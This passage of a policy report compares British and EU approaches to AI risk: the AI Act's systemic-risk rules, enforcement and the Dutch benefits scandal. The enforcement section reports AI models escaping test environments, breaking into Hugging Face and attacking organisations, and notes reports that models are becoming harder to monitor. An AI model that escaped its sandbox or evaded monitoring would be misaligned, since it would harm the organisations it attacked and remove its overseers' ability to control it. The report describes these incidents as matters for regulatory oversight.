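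Rights groups object to talk of extinction for other reasons. Marsh, at AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, pointed to workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, and to a Google data centre that could worsen droughts in part of Chile. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, had defended the Bletchley agenda by saying nobody had done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. Marsh disputed this and argued that existing harms "are not novel, and don't demand innovation", because governments could address them by respecting human rights that people already have.

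That argument is persuasive about welfare decisions, where the remedies are well known and the difficulty is getting officials to apply them. But it also suggests that the two causes often need different resources, so a donor who pays for research on AI agents in Tübingen might not otherwise have paid for welfare lawyers in Berlin.

CeSIA's founders warned donors that AI ethics and AI safety were "somewhat divided" and that they saw "sparks" of that division in France. They were inviting people from both fields to the same round tables. The disagreement that commentators place between London and Brussels also exists within Paris and Berlin.

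### Are the warners a fringe?

The specialist campaigners are few and depend on foundations, several of them British or American. The documents that prompted the twelve MEPs and von der Leyen were American too. But rights groups also rely on philanthropy, and Sunak's summit followed talks with American companies. If foreign influence made a concern inauthentic, Britain's would be inauthentic too. Foundation money helps explain who can afford to write briefings, but it does little to explain why the head of the Commission, or MEPs from five party groups, repeated the warning.

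A better reason for doubt is that these politicians often had other priorities. Macron said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate". The EU has since delayed key rules on high-risk systems, and fears about competitiveness have slowed the rest of the AI Act, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises. The delayed rules protect rights, so growth was competing with protecting rights as well as with preventing catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe is part of mainstream politics in Brussels and Paris, but it had little effect on EU policy before 2026 apart from the AI Act's rules for the most capable models.

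### What the French public thinks

Voters may be more worried than their governments. In 2026 the polling company OpinionWay asked French people about AI on behalf of CeSIA.

| View | Share of French respondents |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Slow it down sharply or pause it | 42% |
| Put safety, rights and ethics first | 62% |
| Put performance and innovation first | 21% |
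| Worried that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
| Fear a loss of control over some AI systems | 75% |

Campaign groups tend to commission questions that suit them. The question about priorities also can't be used to test the contrast between risk and rights, because safety and rights appear in the same answer. The figures on weapons and loss of control are more informative, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people on the continent care only about rights.

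OpinionWay polled only people in France, so its figures cannot show whether the French worry more or less than the British. CeSIA says that people in every G7 country, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, consider existing law inadequate, but it gives no national figures. The French commission cited an older Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA, from May and June 2023, in which 68% of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development, compared with 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese respondents, but it gave no British figure. Ipsos and OpinionWay asked different questions, so the difference between 68% and OpinionWay's 42% is not evidence that French support for a pause has fallen.

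## The systemic-risk rules in the EU AI Act

The twelve MEPs who asked for a summit in April 2023 kept their promise to add rules for foundation models to the EU AI Act. Since August 2025, EU law has required the developers of the most capable models to look for and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control. Britain has no equivalent law, although it is reputed to worry more about such dangers. The EU's rules are narrower than this suggests, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

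### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's April 2021 draft classified AI only by its use. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, the draft did not cover general-purpose models.

*Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (Gikay, 2024) traces this design to EU product law. The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices through a common framework, in which manufacturers check a product against set requirements before selling it. Gikay argues that the Commission largely wanted AI to fit the same framework. This framework works for a lift, which an engineer can test for its one purpose, but not for a language model, whose developer cannot predict everything customers will ask for.

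OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the draft Act was 19 months old. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a version that would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. By October, the negotiators were leaning towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

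In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the danger lay in how people used the technology, not in the technology itself. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, had lobbied against strict rules for models.

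The Parliament's negotiators would not give up binding duties, and in December the two sides compromised. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The three governments also got their codes, but as a way to comply with the law, not a replacement for it.

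The three governments were worried about their own companies, much as IRIS had been when it criticised the Bletchley summit. None had argued that rights mattered more than catastrophe. Their resistance may have pushed the model rules closer to the British agenda. The Parliament's version covered all foundation models and named rights and democracy among the things to protect. The compromise kept the demanding duties only for the most capable models, the ones people fear could cause a catastrophe.

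### What counts as a systemic risk

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. For example, a flaw in one model can turn up in 5,000 products if that many companies use the model for customer service.

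Fundamental rights are therefore part of the definition. They also appear in *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which lists risks that it says "international approaches" have identified. The list begins with deliberate misuse and problems of control, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and models that control physical systems or copy themselves. Most of these would have fitted the Bletchley agenda. But the list also includes harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, so the EU's lawmakers initially covered both kinds of concern.

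### The computing threshold

Nobody can measure "high-impact capabilities" directly, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which is ten trillion trillion single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplications. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but people may discover the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release, as a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of these rules, acknowledges.

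For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

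Two models from Meta fall on either side of the line.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

Meta trained both models on about the same amount of text, so nearly all the difference in training compute comes from model size. The smaller model would also have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

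The threshold can miss a capable model. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 competed with the best models when it came out in December 2024. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that a small model deep inside critical infrastructure may endanger society more than a large one that few people use.

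The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data. The Commission also has to consider the model's benchmark results, its autonomy and how many businesses and individuals use it. It must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but must base the argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

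### What developers must do

A company with a model in this category has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do something dangerous. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. And it must protect the model and the computers that hold it, so that a criminal group or a hostile government cannot steal a copy and remove the safeguards.

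The company tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model without needing a licence. The AI Office can challenge that decision afterwards. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a stricter rule, under which systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. Still, the EU has on paper much of what the business committee found missing in Britain, including access to models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop deployment.

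### The Code of Practice

The four duties are too general for an engineer to follow, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

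The chapter reads so much like the Bletchley agenda partly because some of its authors had also worked on Britain's programme. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned and one of the three groups that drafted the chapter. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British technology secretary and helped to set up the AI Safety Institute.

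Signatories promise to write a safety framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and put safeguards in place throughout a model's life. They also send the AI Office a report on each model. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

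Every signatory has to assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model could help people make or use them;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, such as AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to change people's behaviour strategically.

Bias and privacy are missing from these four, even though they stand beside weapons and loss of control in the Act's own recital.

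| Risk | In the Act's recital | Named in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Yes, as disinformation | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Harm to privacy | Yes | No |

The Code does name fundamental rights as one of five broad types of risk, and companies must search all five for systemic risks beyond those on its compulsory list. But they can dismiss a risk found this way much more easily than one on the list. Suppose a developer finds that its new model ranks women's CVs below men's. It must consider whether this is a systemic risk to fundamental rights, but it can end the assessment by pointing out that much simpler recruitment software has had the same fault for years, so the problem is not specific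 to the most advanced capabilities. If the developer finds instead that the model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, it must carry out the full assessment, because that risk is on the list.

In a longer draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues call this the Code's "fundamental rights gap". They report considerable tension among the drafters over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms already happening. In their account, the large American technology companies and campaigners on existential risk both wanted the narrower focus. The companies had an obvious interest in it, since a duty to remove bias from a general-purpose model could be expensive and perhaps impossible to fulfil.

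Hacker and colleagues concede that the narrow reading has a sound legal basis, because the Act says that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. They consider whether writing text or making images could count as such a capability, since the most advanced models do both. Large-scale discrimination and false information could then qualify as systemic risks. They conclude that this argument probably fails, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense for something so ordinary. So lobbying may have helped narrow the Code, but the wording agreed in December 2023 had already made a broader one hard to defend.

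The Commission's first list of signatories of the Code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the four named risks clearly covers the fake nudes that Grok was producing a few months later, and the Commission brought its case against X under the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues call the episode a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk that arises when a company builds a model into a large platform, and argue that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

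The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

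The first case came almost immediately. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post". The Act's requirement that developers report serious incidents is supposed to prevent this.

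On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models present systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had followed up to ask how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

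*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission will say only that it is still assessing their replies.

The companies have a serious defence. Both breaches happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers were contesting the Act's reach by mid-October, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

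Some of the Act's wording also supports the Commission's case. The duty to reduce systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and the recital on systemic risk says that these risks can arise throughout a model's life. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can apply to a model used internally if that use is essential to a product for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. An isolated security test would probably not qualify. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test than if no customer had used it.

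If the companies win on this point, the EU's rules will have the same gap on in-house testing that the British business committee found in Britain.

Others doubt that the Commission can enforce the rules properly even where they clearly apply. The AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people this autumn, according to a New York Times article in Uuk's newsletter. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss-founded group Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their computing use and test results, and to be ready to use every measure from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

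These complaints are a reason not to overrate the rules. By early December 2026, the Commission had asked questions but fined nobody under the rules.

### The postponed rights rules

The duties on high-risk systems, which do the most of any part of the Act for fundamental rights, have been postponed. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, but the package of amendments that banned nudification tools delayed them. Until they apply, the Act does not require makers of software for recruitment, credit scoring, policing, migration or welfare to show that they chose suitable training data, kept proper records and made human oversight possible.

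| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Full compliance for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
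| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement also affects the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must complete before they start using certain high-risk systems. From December 2027, a city that wants software to help decide who gets housing support, for instance, will have to describe which people it could affect, how it might harm them, how staff will supervise it and how someone can complain. The Commission is consulting on the assessment form and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

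Taken alone, these dates reverse the usual contrast between Britain and the continent. In December 2026, the Commission can fine a company for neglecting the risk of losing control of a frontier model, but nobody can use the Act's high-risk rules against an employer whose software discriminates.

The delay does not show that the EU now cares more about catastrophe than about rights. The Commission argued for it partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Many national governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would be the contact point for enforcement, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites. Other EU laws still protect people from discrimination and misuse of their data, so the employer with the biased software may already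 be breaking equality law.

Economic interests probably explain more than any ranking of harms does. The high-risk duties would fall on thousands of ordinary businesses and public bodies, many of them European, while the systemic-risk duties affect a small number of developers, most of them American. Postponing the high-risk duties therefore relieved far more European companies than postponing the systemic-risk duties would have. France and Germany also had their own industry in mind in 2023, but that time they wanted to weaken the rules on frontier models.

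### Is the Act really about rights?

Mei and Sag, who see the rights in EU technology law as rhetoric, would probably not be surprised by the delay. They trace the EU's preference for managing risk to centuries of balancing rival European states and, later, to the effort to join their economies.

Much of what Mei and Sag describe has a simpler explanation. The treaties let the EU pass laws for the single market and for data protection, but they give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Commission therefore had to present the AI Act mainly as a market law, and it already had a framework for regulating products. Gikay's account of the Act's origins fits this explanation well. These legal limits also weaken Mei and Sag's argument a little, since a government that cared deeply about rights might have produced the same documents if this was its only legal route.

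They have a better case on what the Act gives individuals. Suppose a welfare office checks 10,000 claims with software that wrongly flags 1% of them as fraudulent. A risk manager would ask whether that error rate is acceptable and how to lower it, while a rights lawyer would want a remedy for each of the 100 people wronged. The Act mostly takes the risk manager's approach. Those 100 people will be able to complain to a regulator and, in some cases, demand an explanation, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and Voss has complained that the EU has neglected the subject since.

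The reply to Mei and Sag is that somebody first has to decide which risks deserve attention, and that rights guide this decision. In *Fortifying Digital Europe*, a doctoral thesis based on EU strategy documents and interviews, Lingevičius (2025) treats risk as a political choice rather than a neutral measurement. According to Lingevičius, when EU policymakers talk about the risks of AI, they aim to protect fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety.

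The list of high-risk uses supports this reply. Recruitment software does not physically injure anyone, so a law about ordinary product safety would have no reason to mention it. The Act lists it because a biased program can deny people equal treatment. The bans are even stronger evidence. Except for medical and safety purposes, the Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, however accurate the software is. If the Act aimed only to manage risk, an employer with very reliable software could expect permission to use it.

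The reply is much weaker, however, for the systemic-risk rules. The definition of systemic risk mentions rights, but it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which excludes most of the familiar ways AI violates rights. The remaining risks are close to those that Sunak's government listed for Bletchley. So the scholars who call the Act rights-based and those who call it risk regulation are often describing different chapters. Mei and Sag's argument is most convincing about the chapter that Brussels added last.

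Gikay thinks Britain should avoid the EU's fixed categories in any case, because they regulate some harmless uses too heavily and miss some harmful ones. Gikay would rather have British regulators judge each use in context, under a general principle for classifying risk. This would adapt better to new technology. The disadvantage is that someone who misses out on a job because of a biased program would first have to persuade a regulator that the risk was serious, whereas the EU's list already classifies recruitment software as high-risk, although the resulting duties are still a year away.

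## The Netherlands: a benefits scandal and an interest in frontier risk

The EU AI Act lists decisions about welfare benefits among its high-risk uses of AI. The best-known European example of such decisions going wrong is the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, in which the tax authority spent years wrongly accusing parents of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Two years later PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, began in Utrecht.

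### How the risk model used nationality

The childcare allowance covers part of what parents pay for nurseries and childminders. The tax authority used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored each application on how likely it was to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, it used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.

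This kind of learning can reinforce a bias. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 families, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. Officials check 50 families in the first group and find five errors, then check 100 in the second and find ten. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, it will estimate that the second group makes twice as many errors and flag even more of that group's applications for checking. British campaigners made a similar complaint about the Home Office's visa tool.

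The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the tax authority had been up to twice as likely, on average, to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Removing nationality from such a model may not solve the problem, because postcodes can act as a proxy for nationality.

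In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, called the tax authority's use of nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". It objected to three practices, which BTW Media warns against lumping into a vague complaint about bias: the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and used it to select people when looking for organised fraud. The tax authority should have deleted the records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

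### How a check became a debt

A high score only led to a check by an official. The damage came from the tax authority's view that parents who could not prove every part of their claim were entitled to nothing. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in a year and had to pay €800 of the nursery's bill herself, but had proof of paying only €700. The tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this approach until October 2019.

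The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Officials showed prejudice that had little to do with the risk-scoring model. An audit found that they had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", and the tax authority kept a blacklist that raised a person's risk score for childcare benefits, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database.

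Amnesty's researchers focused on the model and complained that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using it, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported, whereas parliamentary inquiries blamed a hard line on fraud and failures by ministers, parliament and the courts. The inquiries' explanation accounts for more of the harm. Even if the model had selected families evenly, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined many of them. But the model helped to decide which families faced that rule, which is why parents of foreign descent suffered disproportionately.

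### The government's fall and the algorithm register

Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and eventually formed a new government with the same four parties, so the resignation did him little political harm. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

In December 2021 the AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of dual nationality. The AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case a violation of the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. Another fine followed in April 2022, over the blacklist. The first fine comes to less than €140 per family even if only 20,000 families were wronged, and one part of the state was paying another, so the fines matter mainly as official findings that the tax authority broke the law.

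In December 2022 the government opened a public algorithm register, where people can look up which algorithms public bodies use and why. The following month the AP began coordinating the supervision of algorithms across regulators. But in its annual report for 2023, the AP warned that public bodies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for possible fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

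### Campaigners in Amsterdam and Utrecht

Dutch campaigning on extreme risks began before the Bletchley summit. Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It tries to use newspaper articles and public debates to make the public and politicians more aware of dangers that could end humanity, above all AI.

PauseAI is more confrontational. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its supporters held their first protest that month outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. They want an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that these models are safe. The movement soon spread to Britain, the United States and other countries.

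Both organisations are small, but better-established Dutch experts have also taken the subject seriously. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, wrote in *In de greep van AI* (2024) that the idea of superintelligent systems harming people was gaining ground as a scientific hypothesis. It called the idea controversial, partly because it could cause panic and partly because companies and countries might have their own reasons for promoting it.

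### What MPs asked for

The cabinet's first major statement on the new chatbots, a government-wide vision of generative AI from January 2024, focused on their effects on society. The government linked it to an existing digital policy programme based on public values, under which everyone should be able to trust the digital world. Soon afterwards, in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (2024), Jesse Six Dijkstra and other MPs asked the government to study how AI could affect society and democracy. They listed cyber sabotage, mass surveillance, disinformation and the risk "that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems".

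Several requests followed. A Dutch cabinet does not have to carry out a motion, even one that parliament passes.

| Date | What members of parliament wanted | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A study of how AI could disrupt society, including through loss of control | Promised an international AI strategy, which it sent to parliament in July 2026 |
| June 2026 | To know at what point the government would stop or further regulate AI that outsmarts people | No such limit exists; the AI Act is the main framework |
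| July 2026 | An extra EU summit on AI | Had already said it saw no need for one |
| September 2026 | A Dutch AI safety institute | Prime minister in favour; cabinet still studying the idea in November |

The June question came from the committee on public spending. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), the junior minister for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, replied that AI would improve step by step and outperform many people at more and more tasks. The cabinet did not want to base its policy on any single scenario and would watch developments closely, adjusting as the effects became clear. That is a sensible way to handle gradual changes in the job market, but people who fear loss of control think it will be too late to adjust by the time the worst effects are clear.

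The same committee asked whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or able to regulate them. Aerdts said it did not, because the AI Act applies to every system sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took nearly the opposite view in early December, when he opposed a law partly because Britain might lose access to the best models. The Netherlands also depends on foreign models, but it shares its law with 26 other countries, and developers would find it much harder to abandon the whole EU market.

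Dutch interest in frontier AI is often more about access and independence than catastrophe. On 16 June 2026 Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed a motion for the government to take the lead, with European partners, in creating the conditions for frontier models, including computing power and talent. Laurens Dassen, who leads the pro-European party Volt, is also parliament's most persistent advocate of AI rules. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (2026), he requested an EU summit on what AI means for the economy, security and society. He wants Europe to both build and regulate frontier AI, a combination familiar to British ministers.

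### September 2026

The tone changed in September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 10 September Chris Stoffer, leader of the small orthodox Protestant party SGP, asked the government about reports that staff at leading AI companies feared AI might exterminate humanity. The questions appear in Aerdts's *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (2026). Henri Bontenbal, the Christian Democrats' leader, backed Dassen's call to seriously consider new rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026).

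The next day the prime minister, Rob Jetten, supported Dassen's proposal for a safety institute. He preferred to set it up with countries such as France, Britain and Germany, and wanted like-minded countries to define guardrails for AI "much more tightly" (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*, 2026). The Netherlands then signed that month's international call for control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November it also signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

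### The security services

The Dutch security services had been much less worried. In December 2024 the civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the counter-terrorism coordinator (NCTV) published a joint analysis of AI and national security. They concluded that AI able to take control over people was not yet a threat, and called the chance that it would affect national security "very small". They expected most of the danger to come from people deliberately misusing AI. They also discussed discriminatory algorithms as one way AI could undermine social and political stability.

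Peter Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, quoted the conclusion about autonomous AI in September 2026 and asked whether it still held. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (2026) he cited the Hugging Face break-in, which no human attacker had directed. He also saw a legal gap in a draft law on the intelligence services, which describes the AIVD's security task as investigating people and organisations whose aims or activities suggest that they are a danger. Under that wording, it is unclear whom the AIVD would investigate if an AI system unexpectedly began attacking Dutch power stations without its developer intending it. Nicolaï's point is a good one, though the AIVD could probably begin with the company that runs the system.

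The services' public warnings that month were still about human attackers. In AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), they joined the police and prosecutors in warning that AI was making cyberattacks larger and more complex, and told the heads of organisations to make cyber security a priority. This counts as concern about large-scale harm, but it is very different from PauseAI's fears.

### No Dutch institute yet

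The Netherlands has no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Its AI Deltaplan, a set of proposals from November 2025, included one for an institute to inform politicians about AI's social effects and safety. Aerdts confirmed in June 2026 that the national budget contained no money to carry out the plan.

On 6 November the cabinet published a 28-page vision of AI. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduces it with a warning that AI could profoundly change society, the economy and national security. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the cabinet is considering an institute modelled on the British one and expects advice in December. The only sum in the vision is €120 million for the Dutch share of a European AI project. Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger", arguing that a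 government that gives a subject no budget is not treating it as a priority.

The proposed institute may also end up with a different job from the British institute it is modelled on. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) gives cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of the risks the Dutch institute would address. British government scientists study cyberattacks too, but they also test for loss of control, and the Bletchley organisers left disinformation to others. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (April 2026), a study of foreign AI policies by the Dutch international affairs institute Clingendael, includes Britain among its examples but advises against simply copying anyone.

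### One community or two?

The Dutch campaigners form two groups. Lawyers, the AP and the human rights institute use equality and data protection law against discrimination, and they have identifiable victims to help. Barten and Meindertsma founded organisations to prevent a disaster that has not happened. The two groups can support each other's aims, but they need different experts and would judge success differently. An international pause on training AI, for example, would not help a parent get her money back from the tax authority.

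The two concerns overlap in parliament. Six Dijkstra sat for New Social Contract, whose founder, Pieter Omtzigt, had done as much as any MP to expose the benefits scandal. The party grew partly out of anger at the scandal, and through Six Dijkstra it also raised loss of control over AI in parliament. In September 2025 he and Barbara Kathmann, of the Green-Labour alliance, asked for an independent council to advise on AI's opportunities and risks. The following April Kathmann and another MP asked about reports that unauthorised people had got hold of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Their questions, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), covered the safety of citizens' personal data and government computer systems.

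This overlap exists partly because a few MPs handle most digital subjects and deal with whatever is in the news. But it shows that a politician can take up both causes without much difficulty. The cabinet's November vision likewise treats both fundamental rights and safety as public values that should guide the use of AI.

The change in September is hard to attribute to the small campaign groups. Stoffer's questions cite news reports about Anthropic researchers. Nicolaï's cite five newspaper articles, an American investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's account of it, but nothing from the Existential Risk Observatory or PauseAI. Both groups may have made politicians more receptive through private meetings or public debates. Still, events at American companies are the more obvious explanation, and they influenced British politicians in the same months.

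### What one country can show

The Dutch case disproves the claim that nobody in power on the continent worries about losing control of AI. It gives more support to the claim that Britain and the continent differ in what their governments have committed to do. The benefits scandal led to fines, compensation and a public register, while concern about frontier models has so far produced mostly questions, declarations and a study. That comparison is a little unfair to the Dutch government, which has less reason to write its own binding rules on frontier models because EU law already sets them and the Commission enforces them.

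The Netherlands also poorly represents the EU's 27 member states, let alone the whole continent. Few governments have resigned over a scandal involving an algorithm, and PauseAI began in Utrecht largely because its founder was Dutch. A country without a similar scandal or campaign group might care less about both problems. But the Dutch had more reason than almost anyone to think of AI as a matter of rights, and their prime minister still wanted to guard against its most extreme dangers, without treating the two concerns as alternatives.

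## The Nordic call for control of frontier AI and other international texts

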